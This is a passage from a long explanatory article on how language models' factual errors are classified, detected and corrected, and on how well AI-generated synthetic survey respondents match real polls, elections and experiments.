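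Adding one instruction that allowed "I don't know" moved most of the persistent errors into the uncertainty class. The models could apparently express doubt about these questions but did so only when told they could. Users might still have seen no doubt, because a single uncertain response among many puts a question in that class, even if the model's original answer was false and confidently stated.

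The recoverable class has a similar weakness, because a model can also reach the right answer by luck. If it guesses at random among four plausible answers, it has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Gemma answered the median recoverable question correctly in only 17% of 30 rewordings, and Llama in only 13%. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings did not make the correct answer more probable, which rules out hints but not lucky guesses.

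They describe the share of persistent errors as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge, because testing more rewordings can only turn persistent errors into recoverable ones. This follows from their definition, which counts one correct answer as proof of access. But if some correct answers are guesses, the models may lack more of the facts than the test suggests.

The labels were fairly stable. Those from about ten rewordings largely matched those from the full set of 30, so researchers could add the test to an ordinary benchmark with little extra computation. Across temperature settings, Llama gave identically worded answers only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time.

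### Fourteen detection and correction methods

Kim and colleagues used these labels to retest 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods received only the original questions, not the rewordings or the labels.

Seven of the methods detect hallucinations by estimating uncertainty. With the answer-only instructions, their average hallucination score was 0.61 for expressed uncertainty, 0.54 for persistent errors and 0.43 for recoverable ones. The highest score thus went to expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues do not regard as hallucination. When the instructions allowed "I don't know", few persistent errors remained, but the methods missed half of them, compared with 36% of the recoverable errors.

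Correction rates differed even more between the classes. Under the answer-only instructions, these seven methods fixed about 30% of the recoverable errors they detected but only 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that compare several answers were best at correcting recoverable errors, which makes sense because these errors are inconsistent by definition, so another attempt may well be right.

Signals from inside the model were better for detecting persistent errors than signals in the text, which agrees with the earlier experiments using probes. But the detection results varied greatly between methods, and both models are small by current standards, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about a model such as Fable 5.2.

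### Looking up the answer

One way to supply a fact that a model lacks is retrieval, in which software searches a database or the web for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model can then read the answer instead of recalling it. Of the 14 methods that Kim and colleagues tested, three used outside knowledge, and only these corrected persistent errors at a rate well above zero. They fixed about 20% of the persistent errors they detected, a smaller share than for recoverable errors.

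That figure is surprisingly low for a remedy designed to supply missing facts, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the added text often did not contain the fact the model lacked. The methods also flagged persistent errors, recoverable errors and expressed uncertainty at similar rates, so they used outside knowledge even where rephrasing the question might have been enough. About 15% of the 91 papers in the audit concluded that models needed external knowledge, but most of those had never tested whether different wording or settings would remove the error.

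Web search can have a much larger effect when the answer is easy to find. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with search scored 90% on SimpleQA, compared with about 38% for GPT-4o without search. SimpleQA favours search because every answer in it came from a web page. The comparison also covers all the questions, whereas Kim and colleagues' 20% covers only the errors that persisted through every rewording.

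In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search collections of cases and statutes before they answer. The tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without such a search, but still in 17% to 33% of their responses. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support what it said. A lawyer who checked only that a cited case existed would often miss the second kind of error, because the case is often real.

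## In what sense can a generated survey answer be false?

A generated survey answer cites no sources to check, unlike a legal research tool, which cites cases a lawyer can read. If a synthetic respondent agrees that the government should spend more on public transport, that answer is neither true nor false until a researcher uses it to support a claim about the world. Researchers use such answers to support at least four different claims, and the same answer can support one and mislead about another.

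### Four claims and how to test them

| Claim | What would make it false | Data that could show this |
|---|---|---|
| This real person would agree | The person disagrees when asked | The same person's own answer |
| 60% of this group would agree | The group's real share is different | A survey of a representative sample of the group |
| People agree because their buses run late | Their answers stay the same when the buses improve | An experiment with real people |
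| The model itself agrees | Its answer reverses when the options change order | The same question asked in many forms |

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, separate claims about persons from claims about groups in much the same way. Predictive validity means that the generated answers match the same respondents' real answers, and distributional validity means that they match the average, spread and shape of the real answers. Substantive validity concerns relationships such as the difference between age groups. They do not combine the three into one score, because a sample can do well on one and badly on another. Their framework does not cover people's reasons or the model's own opinions.

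A correct answer about one person is weak evidence that a model's predictions contain information about that person. If 60% of people agree with a statement, a program that always prints "agree" is right about 60% of them but contains no information about any individual. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) subtracts each question's average answer and tests whether the predictions still follow each person's deviation from it. In one data set, the predictions accounted for 4.4% of the remaining variation. When the researchers paired each participant with predictions made for someone else, the figure fell to at most 0.04%. The predictions therefore contained a little information about individuals.

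A claim about a group needs testing for its subgroups as well as for the whole. Suppose that 80% of women and 40% of men agree with a statement, and that a model reverses the two figures. If the population has equal numbers of women and men, the model still reports the correct total of 60%. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, use the term "structural consistency" for getting the shares right in every subgroup as well as overall.

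To find out why people hold an opinion, some researchers ask the model for its reasons. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that treat such reasons as support for a simulation. But the reasons are also generated text, and the experiments on snowballing showed that models can produce fluent explanations for wrong answers. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) calls it a fallacy to infer from matching answers that people and models reach them in the same way. Hullman and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which Marcel Binz and colleagues built a new model of behaviour from a language model's explanation and measured how well it predicted people's choices. Claudio Novelli's guidelines for political parties, which he discussed with Karpas, rule out using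 simulated focus groups to learn how voters make sense of politics.

Lin also denies that a model has opinions of its own. In Lin's example, a user who types "Mao Zedong was" is only asking for a likely continuation, and a model trained on English text would probably give a different one from a model trained on simplified Chinese. Researchers can test for a stable opinion without deciding whether a model has a mind. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) lists studies in which a model's apparent opinion changed when researchers reworded the question, shuffled the options or allowed a free-text reply. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models of all sizes seemed closest to whichever groups had evenly balanced answers. A model can therefore appear to share a group's views only because its own answers are nearly evenly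 balanced.

### Respondents who do not exist

Most synthetic respondents don't correspond to a real person, so no one's actual answer can show that a single generated "agree" is false. A thousand such answers can still be wrong as a group if the share of "agree" answers differs from the share in the population they are meant to represent.

Generated survey answers can also include invented facts about a synthetic respondent's life. For a respondent profiled as a college-educated woman in Utah, an answer that she takes the subway to work in Salt Lake City is a hallucination in the ordinary sense, because the city has light rail but no subway. An answer that she left school at 16 is a faithfulness error, because it contradicts the prompt. An answer that her brother drives a bus cannot be contradicted by any record, because the brother does not exist, and it does harm only if someone quotes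 it as testimony.

A correct percentage can also come with a false description of its source. Porter's *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an article for campaign professionals, argues that a simulated answer is a problem because "no voter actually gave it", even if it is accurate. Aaru's figure on maternal mortality may have been about right, but Axios reported it like an ordinary poll result, which falsely implied that someone had asked Americans.

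### A population split 60 to 40

Suppose that 60% of a population agree with a proposal and 40% disagree, and that a model knows only this. If *p* is the share of people who agree and *q* is the probability that the model answers "agree", then the chance that the model's answer matches a randomly chosen person's is

*r = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)*

The formula comes from Li and colleagues. With *p* at 60%, it gives these results:

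| Model answers "agree" | Individuals matched | Agreement reported | Error in the reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 10 points |
| 60% of the time | 52% | 60% | None |
| 80% of the time | 56% | 80% | 20 points |
| Always | 60% | 100% | 40 points |

If 60% of people agree with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" matches the most individuals, but its answers show everyone agreeing. Drawing the answers at 60/40 instead reproduces the true split but matches only 52% of individuals. Each 10-point increase in *q*, the probability of answering "agree", raises the match rate by 2 points, so a reward for matching individuals pushes *q* to 100%.

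Li and colleagues prove the same for any number of options. If opinion is split 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% over five answers, always giving the most common answer matches 30% of people, while drawing answers in those proportions matches 22.5%. But the first strategy leaves out the views of the other 70%.

Psychologists use a similar problem to test human reasoning. In the version used in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a data set for building digital twins, seven cards out of ten carry a 1 and three carry a 2. Participants predict the top card after each of ten shuffles, for an imaginary $100 per correct prediction. On average, always predicting 1 earns $700, while predicting seven 1s and three 2s earns $580. Always predicting 1 counts as the rational strategy on this test, which is right when the goal is to predict cards, but someone asked to show what the deck contains should produce seven 1s and three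 2s.

The conflict remains even when the model knows more about the population. Suppose it learns that the population has two halves, and that 90% of one half agree but only 30% of the other. Giving each half its most common answer now matches 80% of individuals. The reported total is 50%, which is closer to the true 60% than before, but the reported gap between the halves is 100 points when the true gap is 60. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic respondents in Pew Research Center tests tended to exaggerate differences between groups and to make some answers nearly universal. Giving each group its most common answer could produce both distortions, but the example does not show that this rule caused Pew's results.

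### Which training favours the most common answer?

Li and colleagues suggest that models give too many majority answers because training maximizes "accuracy or likelihood". These two goals have different effects. Pretraining maximizes likelihood, and the best prediction for a text in which 60% of speakers agree is a 60% probability of "agree". A model that gave "agree" a probability of 100% would have an infinite loss if any speaker disagreed. Pretraining therefore preserves the split, provided that the text contains the right proportions. Post-training often rewards single correct answers, which favours the most common answer. Sampling at a temperature close to zero also favours it, even if the model's probabilities are perfect.

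*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 pretrained models with their post-trained versions on questions from 20 collections of human data. When people largely agreed, post-training improved the match with human response distributions by up to 40 points, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The improvement shrank steadily as human answers became more divided, and post-training worsened the match on the most divided questions. For a question with two options, the change from improvement to loss corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, so the 60/40 example is in the range where post-training worsened the match.

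Hu and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining penalizes a model for neglecting any answer that occurs in the data, whereas reinforcement learning from human ratings lets it concentrate on one highly rated answer. Their statistical analysis attributes a gain of 6.5 points to the direct effect of post-training, probably because the models followed instructions better, and a loss of 1.7 points to the models' narrower output. However, they read the pretrained models' token probabilities but asked the post-trained models to state percentages, so some of the difference between the models may come from this difference in method.

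Random draws can restore the share of respondents who give each answer, but they can damage the relationships between answers. Suppose the same 60% of people agree with two proposals. If answers to each proposal are drawn independently with a 60% chance of agreement, only 36% of synthetic respondents will agree with both, and 48% will agree with just one, which no real person did.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested 14 "decision models", a new kind of language model that returns a probability for every point on a scale instead of text. The models answered 68 questions about work for the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees. Taking the most likely answer to each question gave a match with the human response distributions of between 0.54 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect. Drawing answers at random from the same probabilities raised this match to between 0.83 and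 0.96, but weakened the match with the human pattern of correlations in every model. In Jev 1.13, one of the best, the correlation match fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.92 on this measure.

### Do remedies for hallucination help?

Most remedies for hallucination assume that a question has one right answer. They can turn a correct sample from the 60/40 population into a wrong one. The calculations below are inferences from how the methods work, not published results.

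One common remedy is to generate several answers and keep the majority. If each answer has a 60% chance of being "agree", the majority is "agree" 65% of the time with three answers, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101. Generating more answers before taking the majority therefore brings the survey closer to unanimity.

The check that Kalai and colleagues used on SimpleQA keeps an answer only if two attempts agree, and otherwise returns "I don't know". If a model answers "agree" 60% of the time and "disagree" 40% of the time, two independent attempts will both say "agree" 36% of the time and both say "disagree" 16% of the time. The survey would therefore report 36% in favour, 16% against and 48% with no opinion, even though everyone in the population has an opinion. Semantic entropy would raise a similar false alarm.

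Penalizing errors does not make the model reproduce the true split either. Its best guess about any individual is "agree", which has a 60% chance of being right. It should therefore answer "agree" for everyone if the confidence threshold is below 60%, and abstain for everyone if the threshold is higher.

A model's abstention also means something different from a person's "don't know". If 10% of voters have no view on public transport, a good synthetic sample should contain 10% "don't know", and these answers are data. When a model abstains because the profile doesn't determine the answer, the abstention reflects a gap in the model's information, and nearly every persona leaves such a gap. Researchers often leave such replies out. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) omitted the refusal option when it compared opinions. It also found that models trained on human feedback gave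 this option less probability than other models, and came closest to human refusal rates. Similar rates don't show that the models' refusals represent the same people who refused, or that the reasons were the same.

Repetition is a poor test of truth here too, because a stable answer shows only that the profile determines the model's output, not that it determines the person's opinion. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė submitted 20 of the profiles again, each of the 14 decision models repeated between 89% and 100% of its rounded answers. Yet all 14 forecast the employees' real answers worse than a table of other employees' answer frequencies did. They also had 31 ordinary language models answer 20 times for each of up to 30 employees. For every model, the pooled answers for all the employees predicted each person better than the 20 answers generated for that person.

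Calibration is more useful. Wu and colleagues used a squared reward to train models to state honest confidence. Under that reward, a model does best by stating 60% confidence in "agree" when 60% of the population agrees. The researcher can report that figure directly instead of generating a thousand respondents. Web search may also help if it finds a real poll on the question, but the evidence is then the poll rather than the generated answer.

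### Measurements and forecasts

In October 2026, Recht asked whether polls are measurements or forecasts. In his account, a measurement must be tied to something that exists and can be quantified, while a forecast predicts a quantity that is not yet known. The percentage of likely voters who would choose a candidate today is a much less firm quantity than the number of ballots cast for that candidate. Recht sees nothing wrong with predicting an election without talking to anyone, since some experts already do so using economic growth and the president's approval rating. He thinks the academic disputes about silicon sampling are about measurement and interpretation.

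A forecast can be shown to be false once the event has happened. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic data with the results of 14 races. The synthetic data had a typical error of 8.3 points in the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in how this comparison turns out, but anyone can check the vote counts.

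A measurement has to change when the thing it measures changes. If news shifts public opinion overnight, people's answers the next morning can reflect it. A model whose training ended last year will give the same answers as before unless someone adds the news to its prompt, and even then it predicts a reaction that nobody has yet observed.

Defenders of synthetic polling can reply that ordinary polls also depend on models. Few people answer pollsters, and those who do differ from those who don't. Morris (2026), in *All polls are models now*, reanalysed one pollster's interviews from before a Wisconsin primary. Adjusting the sample to match the people who usually vote in such primaries cut the error in the margin from about 24 points to about 10. Recht (2026), in *Polls Without People*, goes further, arguing that some standard methods combine a predictive model with a correction from the survey,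 and that a pollster who fully trusted the model could drop the correction.

This reply makes polls and simulations harder to distinguish, but a difference remains. Ordinary weighting changes only the mix of backgrounds, *P(B)* in the formula behind silicon sampling. The answers within each background, *P(V | B)*, still come from people, whereas in silicon sampling they come from a language model. Pollsters also model *P(V | B)* when they have few respondents of some type, but they fit that model to current interviews, which can show that it is wrong.

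### When does a good match justify using the model?

Argyle and colleagues base trust in a model on algorithmic fidelity. They attribute the model's human-like output to human-like associations between concepts, and see fidelity as grounds for applying what researchers learn from the model to people. They ask for repeated support across many groups, measures and sources of data, which would expose a model that matches a population overall but fails in its subgroups, as in the example with women and men. A harder problem is that matches on old questions do not establish what share of people would give each answer to a new one, and their criteria do not limit how different the new question may be.

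Critics say that researchers mistake plausible text for valid data. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) traces this concern through several earlier papers. The concern applies directly to Argyle and colleagues' first criterion, that readers should be unable to tell generated responses from human ones. Someone who reads a single answer of "somewhat agree" cannot tell from it that too many respondents gave the same answer.

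An earlier study by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), supports the criticism using 37 language models and the same Lithuanian survey. The answers looked credible individually, but a simple program that compared whole questionnaires could nearly always distinguish synthetic from human ones. The researchers also used the synthetic data to fit formulas that predict work performance from attitudes and engagement. On real employees, these formulas were less accurate on average than predicting the same performance for everyone.

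Small human samples differ from each other, so a synthetic sample can miss the benchmark without being worse than another human survey. The critics Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė later scored samples on a combined measure of shares, correlations and other properties. A second group of 100 real employees averaged 0.79 against the first group, and eight language models scored higher, the best of them 0.84. On response distributions alone, however, the second human group scored 0.99 and no language model scored above 0.90.

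A more permissive position is that any predictor may be used if it has been tested well enough, however it works internally. On this view, it doesn't matter that a synthetic respondent has no opinions, as long as its errors are known and small. Recht, who is sceptical about measurement, calls language models excellent at prediction and cites work by Eva Vivalt in which they predicted the results of newly published economic trials with surprising accuracy.

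Hullman and colleagues reply that the tests rarely cover the intended use. In the usual practice, which they call "validate-then-simulate", researchers compare a model with people on some questions, then trust it on related questions for which they have no human answers. Such a test cannot rule out systematic error on the new questions, and synthetic respondents are most attractive where no human answers exist. Their review includes a test by Cui and colleagues of 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A researcher who knew only the first figure would have good reason to trust the model, but would often have reported effects that were not significant in the human experiments.

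## How closely do generated answers match real survey results?

Synthetic surveys have come within about 2 percentage points of real ones on a few heavily polled political questions, but they have been off by 10 to 30 points on many other questions. Language models have been better at predicting the effects of experiments than at predicting how many people hold an opinion.

### Pew's comparison with real polls

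On 30 September 2026, Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organization, published a comparison of high-quality polls with synthetic surveys that used digital twins as respondents. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults.

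Pew also examined "timely and topical" questions and how synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge. Topical questions are hard for a model whose training ended before the events in question. On factual questions, a model can usually answer more than the public can. If 30% of adults can name the chief justice, 70% of synthetic respondents should fail to name him, so the model has to withhold the correct answer for the right personas.

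Pew holds that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public. Recht liked the study but asked which of the two sets of answers was right, and whether we should trust an online survey panel. This objection applies to any comparison between synthetic and real surveys, because real surveys have errors too, so election results are a firmer benchmark.

### Two forecasts of the 2026 midterms

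Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, finalized its synthetic forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before election day. For each state, it drew 1,000 personas from a table of 21 million combinations of traits and places, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. GPT-6-sol, a new OpenAI model, then gave probabilities for how each persona would vote. Verasight compared both the resulting margins and the polling averages from the day it finalized the forecasts with preliminary returns.

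| | Synthetic data | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error that remains without the lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners predicted | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error across races, so large misses count more than small ones. The third row is calculated from the first two; for the synthetic data, √(8.3² − 5.7²) is 6.0. Much of the synthetic data's larger error therefore comes from leaning further than the polls in the same direction. Without the lean, their errors differ by less than a point, which could be due to chance with only 14 races. The adjustment to the 2024 electorate may have contributed to the lean, since Republicans did well that year.

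*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) estimated the national vote for the House of Representatives and erred in the opposite direction. Its personas had biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, news. The model then worked through the mental steps that survey researchers think people take when answering a question. The estimated Democratic margin was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas with only demographic traits had leaned less towards the Democrats, so the extra detail moved the estimate in the right direction but much too far.

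Jonaitis and colleagues used polls as their benchmark and Verasight used votes, so the sizes of their errors can't be compared. But one method leaned towards the Republicans and the other towards the Democrats in the same election season, so a pollster can't correct synthetic polls by subtracting a standard partisan bias.

### Verasight's tests on survey questions

Verasight's other tests report the mean absolute error. Suppose 50% of people agree with a statement, 40% disagree and 10% are unsure, and the synthetic figures are 56%, 38% and 6%. The errors are 6, 2 and 4 points, so the mean absolute error is 4 points.

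Verasight began with a poll of 1,500 American adults. The researchers turned each person's traits into a persona and had GPT-4o-mini answer three of the poll's questions as that persona. As Morris and colleagues recall, the model's estimate of President Trump's approval was off by about 4 points, which looked promising. It did badly on a less familiar question, whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes can be built. The model's most common answer differed from the poll's, and it almost never answered "don't know."

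A later test covered many more subjects. In December 2025, pollsters and market researchers contributed questions, which Verasight put to 2,000 adults and to GPT-5.2 with matching personas. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) report a mean error of 14.5 points across 52 single-answer questions. The error was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care.

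An error of 14.5 points is large for questions with about six options each. If the shares for each question add up to 100%, more than 40 of every 100 synthetic answers would have to move to another option to match the human results. By comparison, if the true shares for a question were 40, 25, 15, 10, 7 and 3%, guessing equal shares for all six options would give a mean error of 10.6 points.

For their June 2026 test, Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest synthetic poll they could, combining census profiles with political traits estimated from about 15,000 interviews. For each profile, GPT-5.4 estimated the probability of each answer to 16 questions, mostly about politics. The mean error was 6.6 points.

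The team drew repeated samples of 1,000 people from its interviews to see how much real polls of the same size would vary. Such a poll is off by about 1.3 points on average when the true share is 50%. The synthetic poll came close to this on two questions, with errors of 1.8 points for voting intention in the congressional elections and 2.1 points for approval of Trump.

Increasing the synthetic sample from 500 profiles to 5,000 reduced the mean error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, whereas a tenfold increase in a real random sample cuts its sampling error by about two-thirds. The remaining error came from the model and the profiles, so a larger sample from the same source repeats it.

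The June test may even overstate the method's accuracy, because the same interviews supplied both the profiles' political traits and the benchmark. If Verasight's panel differs from the public, the synthetic poll probably shares some of that difference, and the comparison cannot detect it.

### Which questions do well?

The table combines some of the best and worst results from the January and June reports.

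| Question | Mean error | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Voting intention for Congress | 1.8 points | June |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 points | June |
| Restricting Black Lives Matter protests | 2.5 points | January |
| Whether capitalism works for the average American | 3.4 points | January |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 points | June |
| Federal budget | 11.0 points | June |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 points | June |
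| Trends in customer service | 27 points | January |
| Personal experience of inadequate medical care | 30 points | January |
| Whether employers respect online degrees equally | 33 points | January |

Morris and Leff think a synthetic survey can succeed only if the model has information about how different groups think or behave on the subject, and if opinions follow demographic or political lines. Arguments about protests and capitalism meet both conditions, but bad experiences with doctors meet neither, because people of the same age, education and party have very different experiences.

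A model needs no knowledge of group differences to get the overall total right when every group answers alike, yet its totals can be more accurate when groups disagree. This may be because models tend to give each persona its group's most common answer. Suppose that 90% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats approve of a policy, and the parties are equally large. A model that always gives the most common answer reports that all Republicans and no Democrats approve. These errors cancel out, so the total of 50% is correct. If 60% of both parties approve, the same model reports 100%, because both errors are in the same direction.

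Generated answers tend to be less accurate on new topics than on old ones. GPT-5.4's training ended before the American operation in Venezuela, so the model had no information about it. But the June poll missed by almost 9 points on statehood for Washington, which is an old debate. Accuracy seems to depend more on how heavily a topic has been polled and how closely it is tied to party than on the topic's age alone.

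Questions about behaviour are often hard as well. Morris and Leff, in *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, tested questions about coffee and found a mean error of 19.8 points. The synthetic answers greatly overstated how much coffee people drank and how many of the brands they bought, and also overstated their familiarity with the famous brands. People who write about coffee online probably drink more of it than average, which would produce this kind of error. Opinion questions are not always easier, however, since the question with the largest error in the table is an opinion question about employers.

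The largest failures came from questions that allow several answers. One asked people which animals they could defeat unarmed, with options including a rat, a house cat, a gorilla and a velociraptor. Each option is a separate yes-or-no decision, but GPT-5.2 often chose only one or two obvious ones. Across all questions of this type, it never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of human respondents selected. Morris and Leff left these questions out of the 14.5-point average and advise against using language models for them.

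### Comparison with simple baselines

A synthetic survey can look accurate and still do no better than a simpler method. Chen and colleagues tested this with ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Two Claude models and two Llama models generated answers for about 100 real people per question, based on traits such as age, education and country. The American profiles also included party and political views.

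The main baseline was a lookup table. The researchers took half of the human respondents, found the most common answer among people with each set of traits, and used it to predict the answers of people in the other half. When too few people shared all the traits, the researchers used the most common answer in a broader group.

In the American survey, the table predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly, and the best language model tied with it. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2% using the same traits. In the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while the models scored between 17% and 28%. The models still scored lower than the table when near misses received partial credit.

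Chen and colleagues conclude that the models add nothing to what the demographic traits already imply. That is a little harsh for the American data, though the World Values Survey result is much harder to defend. In the American comparison, the lookup table contains thousands of people's answers to the question it predicts, and someone with a new question has no such table. Matching the table is a respectable result for a model that received none of those answers, unless it had already learned them in training.

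The models did better on overall response distributions. Chen and colleagues measured the gap between synthetic and human distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. When the models gave one answer per persona, the average divergence in the American survey ranged from 0.056 to 0.090. When they gave a probability for every option, it ranged from 0.011 to 0.023, a result the researchers describe as "essentially the human distribution".

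Errors look small on this scale. If 60% of people agree with a statement, a synthetic figure of 90% has a divergence of only 0.09, and a figure of 72% just under 0.012. The best average in the study corresponds to an error of about 12 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Asking for probabilities is clearly the better method, but it didn't bring the models within the margin of error of an ordinary poll.

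The totals also hid errors about groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

### Ranking products

Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs got a much more favourable result with their method of converting free-text replies into ratings. The 9,300 human responses in their test came from 57 surveys about personal-care products, and they report that the method reached about 90% of human test-retest reliability. This does not mean that 90% of the answers were right. The figure is a ratio of two correlations:

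*correlation of synthetic with human ratings / correlation of human with human ratings*

Suppose two groups of people rate the same 57 products, and the products' average ratings in the two groups have a correlation of 0.8. If the correlation between synthetic and human averages is 0.72, dividing it by 0.8 gives a ratio of 90%. Dividing by the human correlation makes sense because human ratings contain random variation that no method can predict. But the ratio can exceed 100%, because a perfect forecast of the products' true averages would have a correlation of about 0.89 with one group's ratings, for a ratio of about 112%.

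A correlation shows whether the synthetic respondents prefer the same products as people do, but not whether their level of liking is the same. If the method rated every product one point too high, the correlation would not change. That error may not matter to a company picking the best of ten toothpaste ideas, but it would matter to one forecasting sales. Verasight's coffee test measured levels, which may partly explain why its result looks so much worse. The developers also tested their own method, and only on one category of products, so independent tests on other products would be valuable.

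### Predicting the effects of experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *AI Forecasting*, collected 70 such experiments with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. All had nationally representative American samples and plans registered in advance. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate the answers of people who had seen each text, and predicted each effect from the difference between the simulated groups.

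The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. *Nature* published a revised version of the study in July 2026.

A model can predict a message's effect on opinion well even when its survey percentages are wrong, partly because the effect is the difference between people who saw the message and people who didn't, and any bias that is the same in both groups cancels out. Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 50% to 56%, and the model predicts a rise from 70% to 78%. Both of its percentages are at least 20 points too high, but its predicted effect of 8 points is only 2 points too high.

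As with the toothpaste ratings, predictions can correlate highly with real results and still be consistently too large. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) notes that models tend to overestimate the effects of experiments. Models are also worse at predicting interactions, where one condition changes the effect of another. In an early version of the work by Cui and colleagues, described in *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions.

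*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reports one of the most convincing recent successes. Models forecast 889 effects from 39 papers on preregistered studies, whose results were first released in 2026, after the models' training or knowledge cut-offs. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations, which is 2.7 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome that splits people evenly. The forecasts did substantially better than predicting no effect every time or predicting the average effect of the other papers.

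The average error was larger, at 0.093 standard deviations, and the mean squared error of 0.0218 implies a root-mean-square error of about 0.15, so a few forecasts must have missed by a lot. Vivalt's result is strong evidence that language models can forecast research findings. It doesn't show that they can do so by simulating participants, because the models forecast the effects directly.

### Do newer models do better?

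*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecasts and real effects rose from 0.07 with GPT-3.5 to 0.89 with GPT-4. The combined forecasts of 119 human experts had a correlation of 0.87.

Later gains on survey questions have been much less consistent. Verasight's *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* reports that upgrading to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and adding more information about each person did not reliably improve accuracy. One configuration's estimate of opinion on immigration was off by 11.3 points. Morris and colleagues also found in their June test that newer models, combinations of models and live news did not help, and sometimes made the answers worse.

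In the study by Chen and colleagues, larger models did not consistently match survey answers better. With single answers to the American questions, the larger Llama model was right 56.9% of the time and the smaller one 49.6%. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 56.3%, below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at 58.7%, and the larger models exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smallest one did. A weak model may fail to use the profile, so greater ability helps at first. After that, a model can become better at reasoning without learning more about what people in a certain group think.

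Changes in method have made a clearer difference. In the June test, asking GPT-5.4 to reason through a profile's party, ideology, voting history and news habits reduced the mean error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. On highly polarized questions, the whole system had about 60% less error than Verasight's first attempts. The system also used far more human data, which would cost $65,000 to $70,000 to collect on Verasight's panel.

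### Survey results in the training text

Many of these scores may be too high because the model was trained on the results. Election returns, opinion polls and reports on the General Social Survey are public. Published polls also give results by party, age and education, so a model can base each persona's answers on the published figures for its group. Verasight notes that a test on past results cannot show whether a model can predict survey answers or is repeating results from its training data.

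Argyle and colleagues' results with GPT-3 fit this concern. Of the three elections they studied, the model's error in the Republican share was largest for 2020, the only one held after its training text ended. But three elections are too few to establish a pattern, and a real change in how people voted could also explain the larger error.

A model that has memorized past survey results can still forecast new ones well when opinion is stable. If 60% of people supported a law last year, 60% is a sensible guess for this year. The latest published poll is therefore the most informative baseline for a question that has been asked before. A synthetic survey that only repeats that poll adds no evidence, even if it closely matches the next one.

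Web search can cause the same problem after training. For difficult questions, Verasight also had the model research each subject and estimate the national result, then moved the personas' answers halfway towards that estimate. This improved the answers, especially on recent events. But if the model finds a real poll, the personas' answers will partly reproduce it.

The best protection against memorization is to test models on results that nobody has yet published. Verasight did this with the Senate races and Vivalt with the economic experiments. Hewitt and colleagues examined unpublished studies separately and found that GPT-4's accuracy remained high. This makes it unlikely that the model had memorized the findings, although it may have read about similar experiments. Chen and colleagues used only survey waves from 2016 onwards, which they call a partial remedy, since much of that data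 was public before their models' training ended.

### Training models on survey data

Researchers can fine-tune a model as well as describe people in a prompt. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters using further examples, such as survey questions paired with the distribution of different groups' answers.

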